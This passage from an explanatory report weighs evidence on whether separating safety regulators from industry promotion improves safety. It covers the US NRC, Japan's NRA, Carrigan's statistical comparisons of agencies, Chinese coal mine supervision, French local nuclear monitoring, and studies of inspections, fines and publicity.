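Before Three Mile Island, both agencies and the industry had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with a large broken pipe. The accident began with a stuck valve, and operators made it much worse. The NRC responded with stricter training and licensing for operators, reviews of control rooms, a new office to study incidents at working plants, and at least two resident inspectors per site.

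The limit on fines also rose only after the Three Mile Island accident. The law had allowed fines of up to $5,000 per violation since 1969, and the 1975 split did not change that. As a result, the NRC could fine the plant's owner only $155,000. Congress raised the limit to $100,000 per violation in 1980.

At the end of 1979 utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police the industry themselves. It inspects members' plants and reports the results to their chief executives. Utilities had good reason to take part because a meltdown at one company's plant could lead the government to close everyone's. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. These figures start too late to show whether the 1975 split improved safety, and the NRC's new rules and the industry's inspections could each account for much of the fall.

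The NRC may have imposed expensive rules after Three Mile Island because it no longer had to promote nuclear power. But bodies that still promoted offshore oil did much the same after Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, so a disaster seems to be enough to make a combined regulator act. If the split had a large effect of its own, it should have appeared between 1975 and 1979, after the NRC became independent and before the Three Mile Island accident, but the precursors from those years show no such effect.

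The NRC's independence from promotion did not stop it from weighing an owner's costs. The last event on its list of significant precursors is from 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor's steel lid. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed this largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, but NRC managers disputed that conclusion. Separation is supposed to prevent such decisions, and this one came 27 years after the split.

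American reactors now appear much safer than in the 1970s. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) gives an average risk of core damage of about 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year, based on plant owners' own studies. But about a fifth of the accident precursors from 1994 to 2002 involved a trigger or type of failure that the plant's study had not explicitly modelled.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Worryingly, emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems when the grid fails, were involved in 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record.

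### Japan's new regulator

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 with a chairman, four other commissioners and about 500 staff. Most of the staff came from NISA, the previous regulator, which was part of the economy ministry. The NRA roughly doubled in size in 2014, when it absorbed a technical support organisation. Its founding law generally bars staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so officials have less reason to please a future employer.

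The law also gave the NRA powers that NISA had lacked. Under the old system, owners chose whether to prepare for severe accidents, and regulators had little power to make existing reactors meet new standards. Since July 2013 every reactor has had to meet much tougher rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power before it can restart.

Japan had 54 power reactors before the Fukushima accident. By early 2026, 18 reactors had passed the NRA's main safety review and 15 had restarted. In November 2024 the NRA refused an application for the first time. It could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor, which earlier regulators had allowed to operate from 1987. The NRA also barred TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant between 2021 and 2023, after finding serious security failures.

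Two cases of falsified data allow a rough comparison of the agencies. In 2000 a contractor told the government that TEPCO had concealed cracks in its reactors. Officials gave the informant's name to the company, and the public learned of the falsification only in 2002. In January 2026 another utility, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data in its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka. The NRA had received a tip-off in early 2025 and stopped its review after the company's admission. The NRA handled its case better, but its reviewers had already broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimates, and it learned of the problem only from an informant.

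In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged NISA independent in practice but suggested making this clearer in law. After Fukushima, Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded nearly the opposite. A second IAEA team praised the NRA's independence in 2016 but found its inspections too rigid, and Japan introduced a more flexible system in 2020. The praise is some evidence of improvement, but it is less persuasive because the first team missed NISA's lack of independence.

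### Separating the regulator from the rules and the shutdown

Restarted reactors have operated for only about 100 reactor-years since 2015, counting their routine outages. If core damage still happened once in 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of none in that time would be about 97%. A second Fukushima would therefore have been unlikely whether or not the NRA had improved safety. Reactors that stay shut also have a lower risk because their fuel gives off far less heat, but this benefit comes from the shutdown and would disappear if they all restarted.

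The effect of the new standards is harder to separate from that of the new regulator, although in principle the economy ministry could have enforced the same rules. The nearest comparison is the Ohi plant, where the government allowed two reactors to restart in July 2012, two months before the NRA opened. The government relied mainly on computer studies of how much shaking and flooding the plant could survive, which NISA checked. The NRA later demanded physical improvements and spent years on most of its reviews. This fits the view that a separate regulator is stricter, but the NRA also had more legal power and more time to learn from the accident. It also let the two Ohi reactors run until their next scheduled outage in September 2013.

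The Tsuruga decision is better evidence because it depended on the NRA's judgement of the geology. Refusing the application left the owner with a reactor it could not use, which a ministry responsible for energy supply might well have tried to avoid. Still, one refusal among the first 19 decisions is not enough to establish how the old agency would have acted under the same law and with the same memory of Fukushima.

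In 2023 Japan's parliament partly reversed the separation. It moved the limit on reactors' working lives from nuclear safety law to an electricity law administered by the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power. It also let owners leave out some of the time their reactors had spent shut down when calculating how much of the limit they had used. The NRA kept responsibility for checking old reactors, but one of its five commissioners voted against the change.

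### The case against a safety-only regulator

A regulator responsible only for nuclear safety may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth, as may a drug agency with no duty to approve good medicines quickly. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, argues that one agency should be responsible for both the supply of nuclear power and its safety. Devanney recalls asking Indonesian regulators to weigh nuclear hazards against those of coal. One answered that a nuclear regulator need not care about coal's problems.

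A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European power stations killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour for coal and about 3 for gas. Delaying a reactor by a year would therefore cause about 200 deaths if coal replaced its output, or about 24 if gas did. If the risk of core damage were 6 in 100,000 a year, an accident would have to kill more than three million people for the reactor to be as deadly, on average, as coal. Modern coal plants are cleaner than many of those Markandya and Wilkinson studied, but the difference is so large that this barely affects the comparison.

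Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that Japan's loss of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident caused more deaths than the accident itself, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less.

It is less clear that a safety-only regulator caused losses like these. Nearly all of Japan's reactors had stopped before the NRA existed. Two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa passed the NRA's main review in December 2017, but neither restarted until January 2026. The NRA's ban accounts for less than three years of that delay, and the regional government did not consent until late 2025. Courts have also stopped reactors that the NRA had approved.

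Weak regulation can also lead to the loss of clean energy. Japan's reactors produced about 290 terawatt-hours in 2010, roughly what 36 large reactors generate in a year, and almost none in 2014. A slow review of a single plant could not lose that much electricity. Anyone who counts the deaths from a strict regulator's delays should also count those that result when an accident shuts down a whole fleet, as happened in Japan after NISA failed to act on the tsunami risk.

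Devanney says separation guarantees stagnation and points to the United States, France and Japan. But American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive. Three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, note in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025) that the NRC has licensed about 50 reactors to operate since Three Mile Island. Most of those were under construction or planned by 1979, so the figure is only partial evidence against Devanney's claim.

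Both sides also cite similar safety records. Devanney writes that the AEC's plants of the late 1960s harmed no member of the public, while Burns and colleagues credit the NRC with 50 years without a radiation death from a civilian reactor. Death counts cannot show which arrangement is safer, because both have zero.

Some of the delay is unrelated to safety. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* reports that NRC commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals since 2019, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. Deadlines for those votes would speed up decisions without weakening any safety rule. A legislature could also require a separate regulator to weigh the harm from delay, including pollution from other fuels. That would answer much of Devanney's objection without making the regulator responsible for the industry's growth.

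### Promotion returns to the NRC

The United States has tried something close to this since 2024, but with much more political control. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed that year, directed the NRC to make it easier to deploy nuclear power while still protecting the public. In 2025 the agency adopted a new mission statement, which says it protects health and safety by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC timeline). Burns and colleagues supported the 2024 act as a prudent reform but objected to what the Trump administration did next.

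In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House. In May he issued Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing decisions. The order also called for nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050. Companion orders allowed reactors on Energy and Defense Department land without an NRC review. For those reactors, a department that promotes nuclear power decides whether they are safe enough, as was the case before Congress separated the two roles in 1975.

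Burns and colleagues called mixing promotion with safety regulation "a recipe for corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst". They also warned that American reactors would be harder to sell abroad if foreign buyers stopped trusting NRC approval.

The president dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. Geiger reports that this was the first such dismissal in the agency's history, and that more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff left during the year. The law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that similar wording did not protect a member of the Federal Trade Commission (NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark,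 Cheuk and Farah, 2026) cites critics who said presidents could use the ruling against the NRC.

The NRC still does not develop or sell reactors, but its commissioners now have little protection from a president who wants many more built. Stein argues that the commission was never fully independent, because presidents choose its members and approve its budget requests. Stein considers the agency's internal checks at least as important. Its staff make their own safety evaluations, and an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews licence applications separately.

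In November 2026 the NRC narrowed one of those checks by announcing a rule that limits the committee's reviews to new designs and other important safety issues, partly to meet the president's licensing deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Routine reviews may well have been a poor use of the experts' time, but someone now has to decide which applications are routine.

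The NRC is also changing other rules quickly. In March 2026 it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, 21 months ahead of its legal deadline. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use test data from Energy and War Department reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still meet NRC requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the agency has enough experienced staff to check both.

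Ho Nieh, who became chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 2026, says that enabling nuclear power is "not a shortcut" and means matching rules to actual risks. Three of the five commissioners, including Nieh, have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. That experience could help them find useless rules, but it could also make them too sympathetic to companies.

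The safety figures so far are not alarming. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, and it found no event at a commercial nuclear plant serious enough to report to Congress in the 2025 financial year. But a government shutdown in October 2025 kept the NRC from completing some of that year's inspections. The rated reactors are also old, and their owners built them and trained their operators under the earlier rules.

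The new policy mainly concerns reactors that have not been built, so researchers will learn little about its effects from accidents and precursors for many years. They could study licensing decisions sooner, counting how often the commission overrules its staff or the advisory committee, and how often it rejects an application or demands a design change as a deadline approaches. They could also compare inspection hours per reactor with those before 2025. Even a clear change would have several possible causes, because the NRC lost staff, its commissioners' job protection and many of its old procedures within about 18 months of adopting its new mission.

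## Statistical comparisons of combined and single-purpose agencies

Between 2002 and 2008, US agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9.5 points lower than other agencies on a 100-point scale of how well they met their programme goals. This estimate covers 144 agencies, so unlike the histories of mining, offshore oil, aviation and nuclear power, it does not depend on a single disaster or reform. But the scale does not measure accidents, and most of the agencies compared are not regulators.

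### Scores for 144 agencies

Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded almost every federal programme with its Program Assessment Rating Tool. Each programme received marks for its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results mark, which made up half the overall grade and showed how far a programme had met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them, then averaged the marks for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

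The budget office and the agencies had already sorted the programmes into types, such as regulation, grants, loans and research. Carrigan classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 93.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 8.3 | 91.1 |
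| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 | 2.5 | 86.8 |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 15.4 points, or 24%, lower than pure regulators. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book gives the difference as "32% lower", but 32% is how much higher the pure regulators scored. The same error affects the review's figure of 17% for the gap with non-regulators, which should be 15%.

Carrigan then adjusted for each agency's funding and for how liberal or conservative experts considered it. Multiple-purpose regulators still scored 9.5 points lower than all other agencies, and the true difference probably lies between about 2 and 17 points. The difference was also 9.5 points when Carrigan compared agencies only with others in the same department, which removes differences between departments such as Education and the Treasury.

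That is a substantial difference on average, but it is a poor guide to any one agency's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen multiple-purpose regulator would still outscore another randomly chosen agency about 37% of the time.

Nine in ten of the other agencies do not regulate, so the 9.5-point estimate mostly shows that multiple-purpose regulators met their goals less well than agencies that give grants, lend money or do research. A government deciding whether to split a regulator needs a comparison with pure regulators, and there were only 11 of them. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true gap between multiple-purpose and pure regulators could be from 1 to 30 points.

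### Whether regulation lost out to other work

Carrigan found that multiple-purpose regulators scored about the same on regulation as on their other programmes, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. Those that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse overall. If agencies neglect safety to promote an industry, their regulatory programmes should score worse than their other programmes.

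This suggests that combining tasks generally worsens performance on both. The two-task model produces the same pattern when the tasks interfere with each other but are equally rewarded. If promotion were rewarded much more, regulation would suffer far more than promotion, so the scores do not fit well with critics' claim that combined agencies sacrifice regulation.

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 14 points below pure regulators on their regulatory programmes, but only 8 points below non-regulators on their other programmes. Having multiple purposes may therefore have harmed regulation more than other work, but there were so few pure regulators that the difference between 14 and 8 could easily be chance.

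An average over 38 agencies can also hide opposite effects. Leasing might crowd out safety in one agency while regulation crowds out research in another, and the two would cancel out. Many of the 38 might not promote the industry they regulate.

The most serious problem is that the scores depend on each programme's own goals. An agency that sets modest safety goals because it also wants growth can meet them all and score well. The budget office reviewed the goals, which should have limited this, but its examiners would have struggled to tell a modest goal from a realistic one in an unfamiliar field.

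Carrigan also tested whether agencies that combine other kinds of work do as badly. Agencies that mixed direct services to the public with other work scored 11 points lower than agencies that did not, a larger gap than for multiple-purpose regulators. Scores were an estimated 7.7 points lower for agencies that mixed loans with other work and 7.1 points lower for those that mixed in block grants (federal money divided among states or localities by formula), but neither difference was statistically significant. Mixing research with other work made almost no difference. Carrigan takes this as evidence that regulation is harder to combine than most tasks. That may be right, but the estimates for loans and block grants are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one for regulators.

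In a 2018 follow-up, Carrigan attributed much of the trouble at multiple-purpose regulators to their having to support and restrain the same target. This finding is better evidence for separation than the average for all multiple-purpose regulators, because a safety regulator that also promotes its industry faces exactly that conflict.

### What staff said about their agencies' goals

Carrigan used surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008 to test the theory that unclear goals cause multiple-purpose regulators to perform poorly. More than 200,000 people completed each survey. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29.1% of employees strongly agreed that they understood how their job served the agency's aims, compared with 32.3% in other agencies.

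Agencies whose staff understood the goals better scored higher. A rise of seven percentage points in the share of staff who strongly agreed was associated with a rise of about four points in the score. But multiple-purpose regulators were only three percentage points behind on this measure, so it could not explain much of their 9.5-point shortfall in the score. Controlling for the survey answers reduced the shortfall by 14%, to 8.2 points. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, the answers explained none of the shortfall.

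The survey is a weak test of the theory, however. The theory is about whether staff know which goal should take priority, but the survey statement only covers whether they know how their work serves the agency's goals. An official in the Minerals Management Service could have known exactly how lease sales served those goals without knowing whether a sale should wait for a safety review. A staff survey also cannot measure confusion among outsiders, which matters in one version of the theory.

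### Why the scores are weak evidence about safety

A mine safety agency could meet its inspection and training goals in a year when an explosion killed dozens of miners, or miss them in a year without a death. The scores may still reflect safety to some extent, since a badly run agency is more likely to overlook a hazard, but nobody has shown how many accidents a 9.5-point difference represents. The Cato Institute's review adds that a heavy-handed regulator might score well while needlessly damaging an industry.

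Agencies that experts considered conservative also scored higher. Carrigan found that a shift in political leaning about as large as the difference between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior was associated with a rise of 11 points, more than the penalty for being a multiple-purpose regulator. This difference would badly distort a direct comparison of the mine safety agency, which is in Labor, with the old offshore regulator, which was in Interior.

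Some of that gap may reflect real performance. *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide* (2024), a study of federal agencies from 2002 to 2022, describes how agencies whose goals conflict with the president's can do worse because they don't adapt to new priorities or because their political leaders choose damaging strategies. Either way, comparing agencies within one department should remove most of the problem, and when Carrigan did this, his estimate barely changed.

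Politicians chose which agencies would have several tasks, which is harder to adjust for. If they combined the tasks that were hardest to coordinate, the agencies given those tasks might have scored badly under any structure. Carrigan points to a bias in the other direction. If governments had already broken up the worst multiple-purpose regulators, the scores of those that remained would make this type of agency look better than it should. Researchers cannot tell from the scores which bias is larger.

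Carrigan compared combined agencies with single-purpose ones. Following the same agencies through a split would have been useful, but the budget office graded only some programmes each year and carried the old marks forward for the rest. Carrigan therefore averaged each agency's marks over the whole period.

### Commissions and single heads

A 2022 study used the same grades to test whether programmes do better under an independent commission than under an agency with a single head. The 75 programmes run by commissions averaged 74.4 points overall, and the 941 run by other agencies averaged 66.3. Adjusting for programme type reduced the difference from 8.1 points to 5.7. On the results mark alone, the commissions' advantage was 9.5 points after adjusting for more factors.

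That happens to equal Carrigan's estimate, but the 2022 study compared agencies by who leads them and how much a president can control those leaders. Carrigan compared them by the tasks they combine, which is the horizontal structure that separation changes.

The commissions' advantage came mainly from research programmes and direct services. The study found no significant extra advantage for regulation, and no significant benefit from freeing an agency's decisions from political review. These results weigh slightly against the idea that political independence improves a safety regulator, but commissions ran only 23 of the regulatory programmes, which is too few to settle the question.

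The study also suggests that some of the 15.4-point lead of Carrigan's 11 pure regulators may have come from their form of leadership, if many of them were commissions. Comparing pure regulators with multiple-purpose regulators that are also commissions would help separate the effect of leadership from the effect of having a single purpose, but there may be too few of either for a useful comparison.

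### Who supervised China's coal mines

China twice changed who supervised safety at its largest state-owned coal mines, which produced nearly half of the country's coal in 2003. The second change took supervision away from the governments that ran the mines. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used both changes to study deaths at these mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005.

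| Period | Who managed the mines | Who supervised their safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–97 | Central coal ministry | Central coal ministry |
| 1998–2000 | Provincial governments | Provincial governments |
| 2001–05 | Provincial governments | New central safety agency |

The central government handed over the mines in March 1998 because they were losing money and it hoped the provinces would make them profitable. The provinces also gained the taxes that the mines paid. In the two-task model, the reform gave the body responsible for safety a larger reward for production.

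Jia and Nie estimate that provincial control added between 1.0 and 1.3 deaths per million tonnes of coal. This is a large effect compared with the average of 2.45 over the whole period, but the estimates that allow for lasting differences between provinces are significant only at the 10% level. Control changed in every province at the same time, so these estimates are before-and-after comparisons. Anything else that made mining more dangerous across China from 1998 to 2000 could have produced the same result.

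Their second comparison deals with this better. In each province, one vice-governor was responsible for industrial safety, and about 43% of them were born in the province they served. Jia and Nie reasoned that local officials could more easily make corrupt deals with mine managers, because illegal deals depend on trust. If so, provincial control should have done more harm under local vice-governors than under outsiders, while national trends should have affected both groups alike.

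During the three years of provincial control, provinces with a local vice-governor had about four or five more deaths per million tonnes than otherwise similar provinces with an outsider. One extreme case, Zhejiang in 1998, accounts for part of this gap. Without it, the gap was between 2.0 and 3.6 in each of the three years and was not statistically significant in any other year. A separate analysis of the number of deaths, rather than the rate, also found that deaths roughly doubled.

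Provinces did not choose their vice-governors at random, and the results become less certain when Jia and Nie allow for unexplained differences that persist within a province. But the gap appeared when the provinces took over safety supervision and disappeared when they lost it, which makes collusion a plausible cause. Provincial officials could also hide deaths more easily while they were in charge, so the true increase may have been larger than the recorded one. The journal version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), reaches the same conclusions about provincial control and local officials.

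The 1998 reform moved both the management of mines and the supervision of their safety from the central coal ministry to the provinces, so it does not test separation from promotion. Mines under the ministry appear to have been safer than mines under provincial governments, so an agency's closeness to companies can matter even when its tasks stay the same.

The 2001 reform is a much closer test, because the provinces kept the mines but lost control of safety. Jia and Nie compare the years before and after the reform and estimate that the death rate was 0.7 to 0.9 deaths per million tonnes lower under the new system. The difference is not statistically significant, and their figures are compatible with anything from a small rise in the death rate to a fall of about two deaths per million tonnes.

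The gap between local and outside vice-governors disappeared in 2001, which is stronger evidence that the reform worked. This fits the theory that separation makes collusion harder, since the provinces still had a stake in production but no longer decided whether a mine was safe. But the reform moved supervision to a central agency as well as away from the mines' managers. A separate safety agency inside each provincial government might have achieved much less.

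Chen, Xu and Fan (2015), in *Evaluating the effect of coal mine safety supervision system policy*, give the central system more credit. They looked for breaks in China's death rate per million tonnes up to 2013 and attribute its steady fall since 2000 to the gradual construction of the new system. But national data include no separate group of mines that stayed under the old system for comparison. Better equipment, the closure of dangerous mines or higher output per miner could also have lowered the rate.

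### Local watchdogs at French nuclear plants

A study of French nuclear plants is a more careful test of outside scrutiny, though not of separation. Since 2006, every French département (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission to monitor it. At least half the members are elected officials, and the rest include environmentalists, plant workers' unions and local experts. The commissions question plant managers, hire independent specialists and inform the public, but they "have no direct enforcement power", as Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) note in a presentation of their study.

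*Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* examined 234 reactor-years of records from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. It measured the strength of monitoring by each commission's budget, which ranged from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. Plants must report minor safety incidents to the national regulator, and the average reactor reported about 13 a year.

Comparing budgets directly with incidents could make monitoring seem to cause incidents, because a council may give its commission more money when the local plant has problems. Bizet and colleagues therefore studied budget changes that followed errors in the councils' revenue forecasts. A council that collects more tax than it expected may later give its commission more money for reasons unrelated to the plant.

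Bizet and colleagues found that an extra €2,000 a year for a commission led to about 1% more reported incidents. More reports could mean that the plants had become less safe or that managers were disclosing more. To tell these apart, they looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot hide because the plant stops producing electricity, and at how much output each reactor lost to unplanned maintenance and other stoppages. They found no significant improvement in safety by these measures and concluded that monitoring had made managers more honest.

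The same problem affects counts of precursor events after a split. Comparing them with counts of events that nobody can hide, as Bizet and colleagues did, would help show whether a rise was real.

The French result is less certain than 234 reactor-years might suggest, because the budgets came from only 14 commissions and reactors at the same plant shared a commission. The average reactor also had fewer than one automatic shutdown a year, so a modest improvement in safety would be hard to detect. Bizet's *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, a conference abstract, reports the opposite result, with larger budgets leading to significantly fewer reported incidents. But *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version of the full study, uses records going back to 1978 and again finds better reporting with little or no direct effect on safety.

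The 2008–2015 study does not test the effect of separating regulation from promotion, because France had the same national nuclear regulator throughout. The commissions added oversight without taking duties away from any existing body. Their effect is closer to what a government might gain by keeping a combined regulator and paying outsiders to check its work.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and employees with less emergency training. The regulator had the same legal mandate at every plant, so the separation of regulation from promotion cannot explain the difference. Being physically close to the regulator was associated with better safety at these plants, whereas officials' close personal ties to a province in China seem to have made its mines more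 dangerous. A reform that separates inspectors from an industry's promoters could therefore lose some of its benefit if it also moves them farther from the sites they inspect.

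## What inspections, rules, funding and publicity do without a reorganisation

Governments can pay for more inspections, publicise violations and tighten rules without reorganising the regulator. Studies of agencies that were not reorganised suggest that inspections and publicity can each make workplaces noticeably safer. When these changes accompany a split between regulation and promotion, the split deserves less credit for any safety gains if the government would have made the changes anyway.

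### Randomly chosen inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms from the same industries and regions. The study used insurance claims to count injuries because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

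In a study that David Levine (2012) described to Congress, an inspection reduced a firm's annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of its injury claims by 26%. The benefit seemed to last at least five years, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

This is better evidence than most studies of inspections provide, because agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. But the study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. The study also leaves out firms that became safer because they feared an inspection, so the full benefit could be larger.

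*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from Europe and North America and estimated that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces than at others, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Only one of the newer studies it found was a randomised trial.

### More inspections and higher fines at US mines

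MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, first completed all of a year's legally required inspections in the 2008 financial year, three decades after Congress moved mine inspection to the Department of Labor. Extra money helped MSHA do this. In 2006 Congress provided $26 million to hire 170 more coal mine inspectors, according to Linda Levine's *Coal Mine Safety and Health* (2010). In October 2007 MSHA announced a "100 Percent Plan" to complete every required inspection, and its inspectors worked nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in the 2008 financial year.

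Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used this plan to study accidents from 2004 to 2009. They split mines into two groups by whether the local MSHA office had increased its inspection rate by more than the median. In the group with the larger increases, accidents by the end of 2009 were about 40% lower at surface mines and 20% lower at underground mines than expected from the earlier trend. Inspection rates had risen by about 40% at surface mines and 10% at underground mines.

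By simple averages, however, accidents per underground mine fell more in the second group, where inspections had increased less. The fall was 12%, against 9% in the first group, between the last nine months of 2007 and the following two years. Gmeiner and Gmeiner point out that the second group was already improving before the plan, whereas the first was not. That is a good reason to compare each group with its own trend, but the result then depends on assuming that the first group would not have improved without the extra inspections.

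MSHA had also raised its fines in April 2007. In a government example, the average fine at one coal company's mine would have risen from $68 to $586. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found no resulting fall in accidents, although they had only nine months of data before the inspection plan took effect. Fines of a few hundred dollars are probably too small to change how a mining company operates.

Much larger penalties may work better. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined coal mines that MSHA had cited for "flagrant" violations, which can bring fines of up to $220,000 each. Injuries fell by 20% afterwards, but output per miner also fell by 6%, so slower work may explain some of the improvement. Regression to the mean could also explain some of it, if inspectors tend to find flagrant violations when injuries at a mine are unusually high.

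*Data Mining Mining Data* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2003), an older study, found much less benefit from enforcement. It tested more than 200 versions of a statistical model of injuries in underground coal mines, and only one version showed enforcement clearly reducing injuries. These mines were already inspected every quarter, so extra enforcement may have added little. The results do not show that the mines would have been just as safe without inspections.

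Regulators also become stricter after a fatal accident even when their structure does not change. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that inspections and penalties increased after fatal accidents, while the rate of less severe accidents fell by 10%. The deaths may also have made managers and miners more careful. Either way, an industry that has just had a fatal accident is likely to become somewhat safer whether or not the government splits its regulator.

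### Press releases about violations

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most workplaces other than mines, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a threshold, set at $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not tell the public about the threshold, so workplaces fined just above it should have been much like those fined just below it, except that they were more likely to appear in the local news.

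Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby. The main sample was 9,761 inspections of workplaces in the same sector as the fined one and within five kilometres of it. Inspectors found about 2.3 violations per inspection when the original fine was just below the threshold, and 0.40 fewer when it was just above.

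That difference understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, according to Johnson's online appendix. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a fall of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

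Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The estimate in an earlier version, Johnson (2017), was 40 or more, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that publicity helped. Serious injuries also fell at nearby workplaces. Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

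### New rules after the 2006 mine disasters

Three accidents in the first five months of 2006 killed 19 US coal miners. Congress responded in June with the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act and left MSHA in the Department of Labor. The act and the regulations that followed required emergency plans, more breathing devices underground, better rescue teams and stronger seals around abandoned parts of mines. They also led to the higher fines of 2007.

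US coal mining deaths fell from 47 in 2006 to 18 in 2009, but this overstates the improvement because 2006 was an exceptionally bad year. Mining disasters had averaged only one every four years between 1985 and 2005, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Coal deaths averaged 30 a year from 2001 to 2005 and 27 from 2007 to 2009. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, more than had died in all US coal mines in 2009.

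Gmeiner and Gmeiner found no change in the accident rate when the act passed. This is unsurprising, because many of the act's measures help miners survive an accident rather than prevent one. A fairer test would be the share of miners who survive an underground fire or explosion, but there have been too few fires and explosions for a reliable comparison. Some measures also took years to put in place. MSHA did not issue its final rule on underground refuges until December 2008, and wireless equipment for contacting trapped miners was not ready by the legal deadline of June 2009.

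Mine owners also weakened the effect of the higher fines by contesting many more penalties, according to Linda Levine. The resulting backlog of appeals delayed the final decisions that MSHA needed before it could impose tougher sanctions on repeat offenders.

### US railways after 1980

Accidents on the major US freight railways fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, while the distance trains travelled doubled. Accidents per mile therefore fell by more than 90%. The Federal Railroad Administration regulated rail safety throughout, so a change of regulator cannot explain the improvement.

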